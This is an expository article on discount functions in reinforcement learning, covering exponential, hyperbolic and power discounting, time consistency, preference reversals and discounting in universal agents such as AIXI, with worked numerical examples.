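# General and Hyperbolic Discounting in Reinforcement Learning Agents

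## What a discount function does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward often comes long after the action, as when a good chess move brings an advantage only dozens of moves later. The program's designer must therefore decide how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. A discount function specifies this by giving a reward t steps in the future a weight d(t), which usually decreases as t grows.

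Nearly all reinforcement learning research uses the exponential (or geometric) discount function, d(t) = γᵗ. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same number, the discount factor γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away.

The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed what economists now call the discounted utility model in 1937. In this model, a person values rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … as the sum d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …, with weights that depend only on the delay. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility, and that choice over time came into the paper as a by-product. As Rawat (2026) recounts in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Tjalling Koopmans derived the exponential form in 1960 from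 two conditions: preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates, and people prefer an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one.

### Agents, policies and values

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of picking each action in each state. Most of this vocabulary follows Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also gives the usual assumption that the state includes everything about the past that matters for the future.

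Rawat uses an example small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager sees whether a bus engine has low or high mileage, then keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns a reward of 1, and with probability one half the engine has high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns only 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and provides a low-mileage one.

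The return is the discounted sum of rewards from the current step onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current action. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

With gamma at 0.9, the manager's best policy is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage. The low-mileage state is then worth 5.34 and the high-mileage state 4.31. In the high-mileage state, replacing has a Q-value of 4.31 and keeping has a Q-value of 4.08. With gamma at 0, only the present reward counts. Keeping the engine at high mileage earns 0.2 and replacing it loses 0.5, so the manager never replaces it. The best policy switches at a gamma of about 0.61, even though only the weight on later periods has changed.

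### The Bellman equation

Exponential weights make these values easy to compute, because the value of a state depends on the future only through the value of the state that comes next. This recursion is the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the policy's actions and the environment's responses. Under the best policy, the agent takes the action with the highest average value of r + γV(s′). We can check this with the high-mileage engine, where −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31.

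A sequence of three rewards shows why the recursion works. Suppose the rewards are 4, 6 and 8, and gamma is 0.5. The return from the first step is 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 9. One step later, the remaining rewards are 6 and 8, and the return is 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. The first return equals 4 + 0.5 × 10, because each later reward has half as much weight from the first step as it has from the second. The agent therefore needs only the discounted total of the later rewards, not each reward separately.

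The hyperbolic function d(t) = 1/(1 + 0.5t) gives the same rewards weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/2. The return from the first step is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The return from the second step, with the weights starting again at 1, is 6 + 5.33 = 11.33. In general, no fixed multiplier converts the second return into its contribution to the first, because delaying the 6 by one step cuts its weight by a third, from 1 to 2/3, while delaying the 8 cuts its weight by only a quarter, from 2/3 to 1/2. The agent can no longer compute the first return from the immediate reward and the second return alone, since it also has to know when each later reward arrives.

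The recursion lets an agent correct its estimate for a state after a single step, using the reward it has just received and its current estimate for the next state. Repeated corrections also converge. David Blackwell proved in 1965 that one sweep of Bellman updates over all states shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most gamma times its previous size, a property called contraction. With gamma at 0.9, forty-four sweeps therefore cut the initial error at least a hundredfold, whatever the initial estimates. Blackwell also showed that, with finitely many actions, at least one best policy is stationary, meaning that its choices depend on the state and not on the time.

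### The jobs of gamma

Researchers use gamma for several purposes, one of which is to keep sums finite. Without discounting, an agent that runs forever and earns 1 at every step collects an infinite total, and so does an agent that earns 2, so we can't rank them by their totals. With gamma below 1, the first stream is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second twice that. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the contraction property also requires bounded rewards and a gamma below 1.

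Gamma also expresses impatience. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for getting out of a maze and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, an escape after a thousand steps is worth as much as an escape after ten, so the robot has no reason to hurry. With discounting, the quicker escape is worth more. Economists treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences and try to estimate it from that person's choices. In reinforcement learning, Rawat notes, it is often a tuning parameter that the user picks.

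Gamma can also be read as a chance of survival. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, lists "a probability of living another step" as one interpretation, alongside an interest rate and a mathematical trick to bound the sum. If the process has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step, the agent receives a reward t steps away with probability 0.95ᵗ, the exponential weight for a gamma of 0.95.

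Finally, discounting can make learning more stable. Distant rewards are noisy and hard to predict, and a lower gamma keeps much of that noise out of the estimates. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lists this use of discounting alongside representing time preference and unknown termination times.

### How far ahead an agent looks

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that hold all but a small, chosen fraction of the total discount weight. Under exponential discounting, the share of the weight beyond the next h steps is γʰ, so γ and the chosen fraction determine the horizon. When γ is 0.99, half of the weight falls within the next 69 steps and 95 per cent within the next 299.

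The usual rule of thumb for the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), gives 100 steps for a gamma of 0.99. The first 100 steps hold about 63 per cent of the total weight, so the rule gives only the scale of the horizon, and later rewards still count. The rule is also useful for converting gamma into real time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview by Kevin Murphy, gives the example of a system that acts every tenth of a second, where a gamma of 0.95 means a horizon of about 20 steps, or two seconds.

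An agent that discounts exponentially has the same horizon at every time step. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

### Other discount functions

The alternatives differ in shape and in the point from which they count time. Under sliding discounting, a reward's weight depends only on its delay from the present, so the agent reapplies the same weights from each new step. Under fixed-origin discounting, a reward due at step 50 of the agent's life keeps the same weight as that step approaches. In the table, t is the delay from now and n is the step of the agent's life, counted from 1, at which the reward arrives.

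| Discount function | Weight | Counted from | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γᵗ | now | constant |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | now | none, as the weights have an infinite sum |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 for t = 0, then βδᵗ, with β and δ below 1 | now | constant |
| Constant look-ahead | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | now | constant, at most H |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | start of life | shrinks with age |
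| Power | 1/nᵖ, with p above 1 | start of life | grows with age |

An agent with exponential weights ranks its options the same way whether it counts time from the start of its life or from the present, because switching between the two multiplies every remaining weight by the same number.

Researchers study hyperbolic discounting because of evidence from psychology. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more and more gently. A smaller k makes the agent more farsighted. The hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, which complicates the theory. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) suggests raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes little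 else.

The quasi-hyperbolic function, which the economist David Laibson introduced, approximates this shape with two parameters. All delayed rewards are multiplied once by a factor β, and their weights then fall exponentially with delay. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the function is appealing because it approximates hyperbolic discounting in discrete time and stays easy to analyse.

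Constant look-ahead and fixed lifetime both give full weight to some rewards and none to the rest, but they differ in how the planning horizon changes over time. An agent with a fixed lifetime and ten steps left plans ten steps ahead, then nine, and so on down to one, while an agent with constant look-ahead plans ten steps ahead every time. Game programs that search to a fixed depth use constant look-ahead.

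An agent with power discounting looks further ahead as it ages. For the closely related weights 1/(n(n + 1)), Hutter calculates that at step 100 exactly half of the remaining weight lies in the next 100 steps, and at step 1,000 exactly half lies in the next 1,000. Hutter finds this natural and remarks that people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived.

The choice of discount function can change what an agent does even in a simple task. Moghimi and colleagues put an agent on a grid where it must commit to one of several targets. The nearest gives an average reward of 20 after one step, and the next gives an average of 35 after three. With exponential discounting and a gamma of 0.8, these rewards are worth 16 and 17.92, so the agent continues to the second target. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, they are worth 10 and 8.75, so the agent stops at the first.

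### Preference reversal

That difference is one of degree, and an exponential agent with a lower gamma would also have stopped early. Hyperbolic weights can also reverse an agent's preference when two rewards are delayed equally, which no gamma can do. With d(t) = 1/(1 + 0.5t) again, an agent choosing between 10 points now and 15 points in three steps values the 15 at 15/2.5 = 6 and takes the 10. If both rewards are delayed by the same additional amount, and that amount is more than four steps, the agent prefers the 15.

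| Added delay | Value of the 10 points | Value of the 15 points | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 10.00 | 6.00 | 10 points |
| 4 steps | 3.33 | 3.33 | neither |
| 10 steps | 1.67 | 2.00 | 15 points |

The ranking has flipped even though the rewards and the time between them are the same. This is a preference reversal, and people show it too. Lattimore and Hutter mention the common finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after the 30 days have passed, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

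No exponential function can produce the flip. After an added delay of s steps, the 10 points are worth 10γˢ and the 15 points are worth 15γˢ⁺³. The ratio of the second value to the first is 1.5γ³, which does not depend on s. This ratio exceeds 1 if gamma is above about 0.874, so the agent prefers the 15 points at every delay, while with a lower gamma it prefers the 10 points at every delay. The added delay cancels in the same way for any two rewards and any gap between them. For the hyperbolic function the ratio is 1.5(1 + 0.5s)/(2.5 + 0.5s), which starts at 0.6, passes 1 at four steps and rises towards 1.5, because a three-step wait reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion the further off the wait is.

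Other functions in the table also reverse the agent's preference. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, a quasi-hyperbolic agent takes the 10 points when they are immediate but switches to the 15 as soon as both rewards lie in the future. An agent with a constant look-ahead of 12 steps switches in the other direction. It prefers the 15 points when they are three steps away, but ten more steps of delay put them beyond its look-ahead, so it prefers the 10.

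Whether a preference reversal makes an agent abandon a plan depends on where the agent starts counting delay. Suppose the hyperbolic agent is ten steps from the smaller reward of 10 points and plans to wait for the larger reward of 15. If its weights slide, so that it always counts delay from the current step, it will prefer the 10 points once they are fewer than four steps away, and it will take them. This plan reversal happens without any new information. If the agent instead keeps counting from the step where it made the plan, the 10 points keep the weight 1/6 and the 15 points keep the weight 1/7.5 however close they come, and the agent waits as planned. Among sliding functions, only the exponential rules out such changes of plan in every environment, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955.

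## Which discount functions let an agent keep to its plans

Sliding and fixed-origin discounting are special cases of a scheme in which an agent can use different weights at every age. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves which weights let an agent keep to its plans in every environment. It also shows how badly an agent can do with other weights, and puts an upper bound on the loss when the weights nearly meet this condition.

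### The discount matrix

Let d(j, n) be the weight that an agent of age j gives to a reward at step n of its life. At age j, the agent ranks plans by the sum of their expected rewards from step j onward, each multiplied by its weight. The weights for each age form a discount vector, and Lattimore and Hutter use these vectors as the columns of a discount matrix.

With sliding discounting, each column is the previous one shifted down a step. With fixed-origin discounting, a given reward has the same weight in every column. The matrix also allows weights that follow neither pattern. Lattimore and Hutter want this freedom partly because how far ahead people plan changes with age. Children plan a few months or years ahead, while adults also think about retirement.

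The table shows part of the matrix for the sliding hyperbolic function d(t) = 1/(1 + 0.5t). The table's last column gives the weight at age 2 divided by the weight at age 1.

| Step of the reward | Weight at age 1 | Weight at age 2 | Weight at age 3 | Age 2 ÷ age 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | – | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
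| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The environment may involve chance, and its response may depend on everything that has happened so far. Lattimore and Hutter assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that rewards in the very distant future add almost nothing to the total, since otherwise there may be no best plan. This always holds when the discount weights have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so for them the theory covers only environments whose later rewards shrink fast enough or stop.

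A discount matrix is time consistent if, in every environment, the plans that are best at one age are also best at every other age for the steps still to come. A plan here is a policy that specifies an action for every possible history, so an agent that changes course because of something it has observed may still be following its plan.

### The condition for consistency

By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, a discount matrix is time consistent exactly when each later vector is a positive multiple of the first on the steps still to come. In symbols, for every age j there must be a number αⱼ > 0 such that

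d(j, n) = αⱼ d(1, n) for every step n ≥ j.

If the sliding hyperbolic function were consistent, every entry in the last column of the table would be the same. The entries fall from 1.50 to 1.20, so the function is inconsistent. An exponential function with a gamma of 0.5 would give 2 in every row of that column.

One direction of the proof is short. If all the remaining weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so does the value of every plan for the remaining steps, and the plans keep the same ranking. For example, if the weights double, two plans worth 6 and 5 become worth 12 and 10.

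Conversely, Lattimore and Hutter show that any violation of the condition makes an agent change its mind in at least one environment. If the weights at age j are not a multiple of the weights at age 1, then, leaving aside weights of zero for now, the relative weight of at least two future steps must differ between the two ages. In the table, a reward at step 4 has 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 times the weight of a reward at step 3 when the agent is at age 1, but only 0.67 times when it is at age 3.

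Suppose that at step 3 the agent can take a reward of r immediately or wait for a reward of 1 at step 4, where r is halfway between the two ratios, at about 0.73. At age 1, the earlier reward is worth 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.37 and the later one 0.40, so the agent plans to wait. At age 3, the earlier reward is worth 0.73 and the later one 0.67, so the agent takes the earlier one. The same construction works for any two unequal ratios, because there is always a number between them.

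Zero weights need a separate argument. Lattimore and Hutter consider a reward that has zero weight at one age and positive weight at another, and give the agent a choice between that reward and nothing. Both options are equally good when the weight is zero, but only the reward is best when the weight is positive, so the sets of best plans differ between the two ages.

Consistency is a demanding property because it must hold in every environment. An agent with inconsistent weights may still keep to its plans in most of the situations it meets. For example, when two rewards are three steps apart, an agent using the hyperbolic function in the table can abandon a plan to wait for the larger one only if the smaller is between 40 and 100 per cent of the larger. It will wait for 15 points even when it could have 5 immediately, because 15 points three steps later are still worth 6.

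### Why sliding weights must be exponential

With a sliding function, a reward at step n has weight d(n − 1) at age 1 and d(n − 2) at age 2. The theorem requires d(n − 2) = α₂d(n − 1) for every n from 2 onward, so each weight is the previous one divided by α₂. If we write γ for 1/α₂ and set d(0) = 1, this gives d(t) = γᵗ, the exponential function.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) reached this result in continuous time and without chance events. He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can revise the plan at any moment. Under the best plan, a little extra consumption has the same discounted benefit at every date. When the person replans later, the discount function starts from the new date. The old plan remains best for every such person only if the discount weights fall at the same proportional rate at every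 delay.

Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the discount weights. A person with 13 units and hyperbolic weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/2 on three dates plans to consume 6, 4 and 3. At the second date 7 units are left, but the weights on the last two dates are now 1 and 2/3, so the person consumes 4.2 units instead of 4 and leaves 2.8. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and a stock of 7, the plan is 4, 2 and 1. At the second date the remaining 3 units still divide into 2 and 1, as planned.

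Strotz explained the result by comparing calendar years. Under exponential discounting, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a decision made in 1956 about how to divide consumption between them still stands in 1957. He called this the "harmony case" and doubted that people are born discounting this way. He supposed that most people naturally overvalue the near future and learn from parents and social pressure to plan consistently.

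*A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) examines the same question for systems with random disturbances and again gives the exponential function as the answer.

### Weights attached to dates

The theorem also shows how to make any discount function consistent, by assigning a weight w(n) to each step of the agent's life and using the same weights at every age. Then d(j, n) = w(n), and every αⱼ equals 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that all consistent discounting has this form, apart from the scale of the weights.

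A fixed lifetime is the simplest example of discounting that lets an agent keep to its plans. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses one because a fixed-length horizon that slides forward would make its agents inconsistent.

Hyperbolic discounting is also consistent over time if the delays are measured from a fixed date. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that consistency depends less on the shape of the curve than on whether the weights are attached to dates or to delays. In his example, he plans in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter, discounting at 10 per cent a year until 2015 and at 5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2025 because he expects her impatience to change. In 2014 he will still discount the year from 2015 to 2016 at 5 per cent, so he will keep to the plan. The plan would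 be at risk only if each year he applied the 10 per cent rate to the next seven years.

An agent can even discount hyperbolically from the present at every age and remain consistent, if k falls at the right rate. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, gives the example of an agent that, at date t, weights consumption at date s by t/s. For a delay of τ = s − t, this weight equals 1/(1 + τ/t), which is hyperbolic with k = 1/t. The weight is also t multiplied by 1/s, and the factor t is the same for every future date, so it can't affect the ranking of plans.

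In general, a hyperbolic agent stays consistent if 1/k increases by 1 with each step of age. Suppose k is 1/2 at age 1, 1/3 at age 2 and 1/4 at age 3. At age 1, rewards at steps 2, 3 and 4 have weights 2/3, 2/4 and 2/5. At age 2, they have weights 1, 3/4 and 3/5, each 1.5 times as large as before. Other changes in k generally make the agent inconsistent. For example, *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) studies an agent whose k fluctuates as it consumes a resource, and the resulting weights are inconsistent.

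An agent can discount exponentially at every age and still abandon its plans. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies an agent that discounts exponentially at each step, but with a gamma that can change between steps. Suppose the agent has a gamma of 0.9 when it plans to pass up 10 points for 15 points three steps later. Relative to the 10, the 15 are then worth 15 × 0.9³ = 10.9. If gamma has dropped to 0.8 by the time the 10 points are available, the 15 are worth only 7.7 and the agent takes the 10. The agent applies the gamma it has at the time of the decision to the whole future, whereas each of Rasmusen's rates belongs to a particular year.

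These consistent alternatives are compatible with Strotz, who also distinguished dates from delays. He might value champagne more on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that extra weight would not change as the day approached. He put such effects into the utility of each date and kept only the effect of delay in the discount function. Drouhin observes that this makes the exponential a mathematical artefact, because a utility that varies with the date can include the exponential factor. An earlier paper, *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (Drouhin, 2009), challenged the common reading of Strotz, that only exponential discounting is compatible with consistent choice.

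A practical drawback of fixed-origin discounting is that the agent needs to know its age, and its choices depend on when the count began. If its designer resets the count to step 1, the agent goes back to the preferences it had at the start.

### An agent that postpones for ever

Inconsistent weights can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect only one reward. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. At each step, the agent either collects the reward on offer or moves on and earns nothing for that step.

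An agent with a constant look-ahead of two steps sees only the rewards available at the current step and the next. At step 1, it can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it moves on and plans to collect at step 2. At step 2, however, it can also see the 3/4 available at step 3, so it moves on again. This repeats at every step, so the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never earns anything.

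A longer look-ahead doesn't help. An agent that gives full weight to the next 100 steps always plans to collect at the last of them, but that last step moves one step later every time the agent acts, so it never collects.

An agent that discounts exponentially eventually stops waiting and collects the reward. With a gamma of 0.9, collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 and 0.583 when viewed from step 1, and later steps are worth less. The agent therefore plans to collect at step 3. When it reaches step 3, collecting immediately is worth 0.75, while waiting one more step for 0.80 is worth only 0.72, so it collects as planned. An agent with a higher gamma would wait longer, but any gamma below 1 gives a finite stopping time, because the rewards grow more and more slowly while each step of delay reduces their value by the same proportion.

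The agent also keeps to its plan under the sliding hyperbolic function with k = 0.1, collecting at step 3 as it planned at step 1. The endless delay in this environment depends on giving the next step as much weight as the present one. But with other rewards, a hyperbolic agent can also delay endlessly, as a simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) showed.

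Game programs that search to a fixed depth have, in principle, the same weakness as the look-ahead agent. Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes serious trouble in practice, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps improving as long as the player waits. An agent that foresees its own changes of mind could also avoid the problem by taking its later decisions into account when it chooses.

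### Weights that are nearly consistent

Computers store numbers with small rounding errors, so even an exponential agent's weights may fail the condition slightly. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem limits the resulting regret at age 1, which is the value of the best plan at that age minus the value of what the agent does when it replans at every step. Both values use the weights from age 1. The two-step look-ahead agent has a regret of 2/3, since it could have collected 2/3 at step 2 and gets nothing.

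Let Δ(j, j + 1) be the total absolute difference between the weights at ages j and j + 1, added up over the steps from j + 1 onward. Choose a small number ε, and let t be a step so late that, at age 1, all rewards from then on are worth at most ε, whatever the agent does. The theorem then gives

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(t − 1, t).

The proof proceeds one age at a time. Replacing the weights of age 1 with those of age 2 changes the measured loss by at most Δ(1, 2), because no reward exceeds 1. The best plan at age 2 is at least as good, under the weights of age 2, as continuing the plan from age 1, so Lattimore and Hutter can substitute it without lowering the bound. They repeat the step until time t, after which at most ε can still be gained or lost. The bound in Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper had an extra term, which the later version removes.

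Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps and every stored weight is within 10⁻¹² of its correct, consistent value. The weight for any step then changes by at most 2 × 10⁻¹² from one age to the next. Adding these changes over all ages and remaining steps gives a regret of at most about one millionth. Rounding errors can still flip a choice between two nearly equal options, but they can't add up to a large regret like the look-ahead agent's.

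The value of each Δ depends on how the discount weights are scaled. An exponential agent never changes its plans, but each Δ equals 1 if the agent resets the weight of the present to 1 at every step, and 0 if it keeps the scale it had at age 1. Scaling doesn't affect behaviour, so we can use whichever scale gives the smallest bound.

The theorem also covers programs that cut off a consistent discount function after N steps because they can't search further. Each time the agent ages by one step, one new reward enters its view, and Δ is the weight of that reward. The regret is at most the sum of the weights from roughly step N to step 2N. With a gamma of 0.9, this sum is more than 2 for a search of 10 steps, about 0.05 for 50 steps and less than 0.0003 for 100 steps. A deep enough search therefore keeps the regret small when the weights have a finite sum. The look-ahead agent has no such guarantee,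 because each new reward enters its view with a full weight of 1.

Lattimore and Hutter show that the general bound cannot be improved by much. They construct an agent that always gives weight to future rewards but none to the current one, in an environment where the rewards increase slightly each time it waits. In a case with t = 12, the bound can be 10.02 and the regret 9.90.

### Preference reversals, plan reversals and planned changes

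An agent can show a preference reversal at a single age, by ranking a near pair of rewards differently from a distant pair, whereas a plan reversal happens over time. If an agent behaves differently at different ages because it planned to from the start, that is neither kind of reversal.

An agent with hyperbolic weights can behave the same way at every age and still break its plans. Suppose that an agent with the weights 1/(1 + 0.5t) repeatedly meets the choice between 10 points at once and 15 points in three steps. If the weights slide, so that t is always counted from the present, it takes the 10 points every time, even though it keeps planning to wait for the 15.

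If the agent instead counts time from step 1 of its life, it takes the 10 points before step 5, is indifferent at step 5, and waits for the 15 points from step 6 onward. It planned this switch at step 1 and follows that plan exactly, though an observer may think it changed its mind. Agents whose horizons grow with age change their behaviour in this way.

| Discounting | Preference reversal at one age | Plan reversal | Planned change with age |
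|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, constant gamma | no | no | no |
| Hyperbolic, sliding, constant k | yes | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, fixed origin | yes | no | yes |
| Exponential at each age, gamma falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | no | yes | no |

An agent may also be right to change its preferences in response to experience. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes an agent that should adapt its preferences as the risk it expects falls over time.

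*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) explains why people easily confuse preference reversals with plan reversals. Economists call preferences stationary if delaying two dated rewards equally never changes their ranking, which rules out preference reversals. Preferences are time invariant if they depend only on delays from the present and not on the calendar date, as under sliding discounting. Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Someone who assumes time invariance can therefore infer from a preference reversal that a person's preferences are time inconsistent, but the inference fails without that assumption.

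In *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that only time consistency, not stationarity, has any intuitive appeal. A person's preferences about drinking wine on different days can violate stationarity even if their present and future selves agree about what to drink on day 10.

Halevy tested the assumption on students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between a payment of either $10 or $100 and a varying amount one week later. In the main experiment, they made this choice once with the earlier payment available immediately and once with it four weeks away. Four weeks later, when that payment had become immediate, they chose again. A second experiment used a gap of five weeks. The analysis covered 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second.

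More than half of the students were time consistent, but only about three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did too. So many students changed their choices over time without having shown a preference reversal at the start, while others showed one and kept to their choices. Drouhin concludes that experimenters can establish inconsistency only by measuring the same person's preferences on different dates, but almost all older experiments on discounting had asked people on a single date.

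## Universal agents with arbitrary discount sequences

An agent can keep to its plans with any discount weights tied to fixed dates, so consistency alone doesn't determine which weights to use. The choice matters a great deal for universal agents, idealised agents that must learn to act well in any environment a computer program could simulate.

### AIμ and AIXI

AIμ is an ideal agent that knows its environment's probabilities, μ. Given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, μ gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. AIμ considers every possible future, assumes that it will choose well later, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. The endlessly postponing agent that Lamont and colleagues simulated was an approximation of AIμ.

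AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans in the same way but does not know μ. It gives every computable environment a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. After every step it updates these weights by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action for the weighted mixture. Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 10 and 12 bits long. The simpler environment starts with four times the weight of the other. If the agent then observes something that has probability 0.1 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the more complex one, the more complex one becomes twice as likely.

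No program can run AIXI, and Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even find its actions by revising a guess until it settles. Such a program does exist for a version of AIXI that may fall short of the best value by a small amount ε.

Universal agents can't rely on two conveniences of ordinary reinforcement learning, Markov states and the ability to return to earlier situations. A computable environment can respond to the agent's entire history, and the agent never sees the same history twice, so it can't learn a value for each state by revisiting it. Hutter adds that some changes in real environments, such as losing an arm, are irreversible.

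A universal agent also has no natural choice of gamma. The designer of a single task can fit gamma to that task, but any fixed horizon is too short for some computable environment. Moving gamma towards 1 doesn't solve this. If an agent is offered a single reward that grows from 1/2 towards 1 until collected, it waits longer as gamma increases, and in the limit it never collects the reward.

### Horizons that grow with age

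Let w(n) be the weight of a reward at step n of the agent's life, and let W(t) be the sum of all weights from step t onward. We assume that this sum is finite. The normalised value at age t is

V(t) = [w(t)r(t) + w(t + 1)r(t + 1) + …] / W(t).

This is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Dividing by W(t) makes values at different ages comparable without changing which plan is best. If we didn't divide, every value would shrink towards zero as the agent aged, so even a terrible agent would appear to approach the best possible value.

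The ε-effective horizon at age t is the smallest number of steps k for which W(t + k)/W(t) is at most ε. Rewards beyond it can change the normalised value by at most ε. This horizon is the same at every age, for every ε, only under exponential discounting.

For power discounting, the weights 1/(n(n + 1)) are the easiest to work with. Each weight equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so all but the first term cancels in the sum from step t, giving W(t) = 1/t. The share of weight beyond the next k steps is therefore t/(t + k), which is one half when k = t. An agent at age 100 has to look 1,900 steps ahead to cover 95 per cent of its remaining weight. The weights 1/n² have almost the same sums, so half of their remaining weight also falls in about the next t steps. With other powers the horizon is still proportional to age. Half of the remaining weight falls in about the next 0.41t steps for 1/n³ and about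 the next 3t steps for 1/n¹·⁵.

The table compares four sequences by the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight.

| Weight of step n | At age 100 | At age 10,000 | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ⁿ | 69 | 69 | none |
| e^(−√n)/√n | about 14 | about 139 | as the square root of age |
| 1/(n(n + 1)) | 100 | 10,000 | in proportion to age |
| 1/(n ln² n) | about 10,000 | about 100 million | as the square of age |

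A Bellman equation still holds for all of these sequences, but it depends on the agent's age. If g(t) = W(t + 1)/W(t), then under a given policy, V(t) is the expected value of (1 − g(t))r(t) + g(t)V(t + 1). With exponential weights, g(t) equals gamma at every age. With the weights 1/(n(n + 1)), g(t) is t/(t + 1), which is 0.9 at age 9, 0.99 at age 99 and 0.999 at age 999. This agent resembles one whose gamma rises with age, but it accounts for the later values of gamma from the start, so it doesn't change its plans.

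Hutter recommends weights of 1/n² because they don't require the designer to choose a time scale. The designer must choose gamma for an exponential agent and a final step for an agent with a fixed lifetime, but the horizon of a power-discounting agent depends only on its age.

### Discounted value and average reward

A designer who can't choose a time scale might prefer to drop discounting and maximise average reward. Hutter asks when the two measures agree for a given sequence of rewards. He compares the average reward from step 1 to step m, as m grows, with the normalised discounted value from step t onward, as t grows. He assumes rewards are bounded and the discount weights are positive and never increase.

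His most general result is that if both measures converge, they have the same limit. This holds in any environment and for any such weights, including exponential ones. But one measure can converge without the other, depending on how fast the horizon grows. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does, and if it grows at most in proportion to age, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. Under power discounting the horizon grows in proportion to age, so either both measures converge or neither does.

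Hutter measures the horizon here by W(t)/w(t). This is 1/(1 − γ) for exponential weights, which matches the usual rule of thumb, and t + 1 for the weights 1/(n(n + 1)). He also shows that neither growth condition can be weakened, because any weights that violate either one fail for some sequence of rewards.

Three sequences of ones and zeros illustrate the result. In the table, gamma is 0.9.

| Rewards | Average so far | Exponential value | Value with 1/(n(n + 1)) | Value with 1/(n ln² n) |
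|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | settles at 1/2 | alternates between 0.53 and 0.47 | settles at 1/2 | settles at 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | settles at 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | settles at 1/2 | settles at 1/2 |
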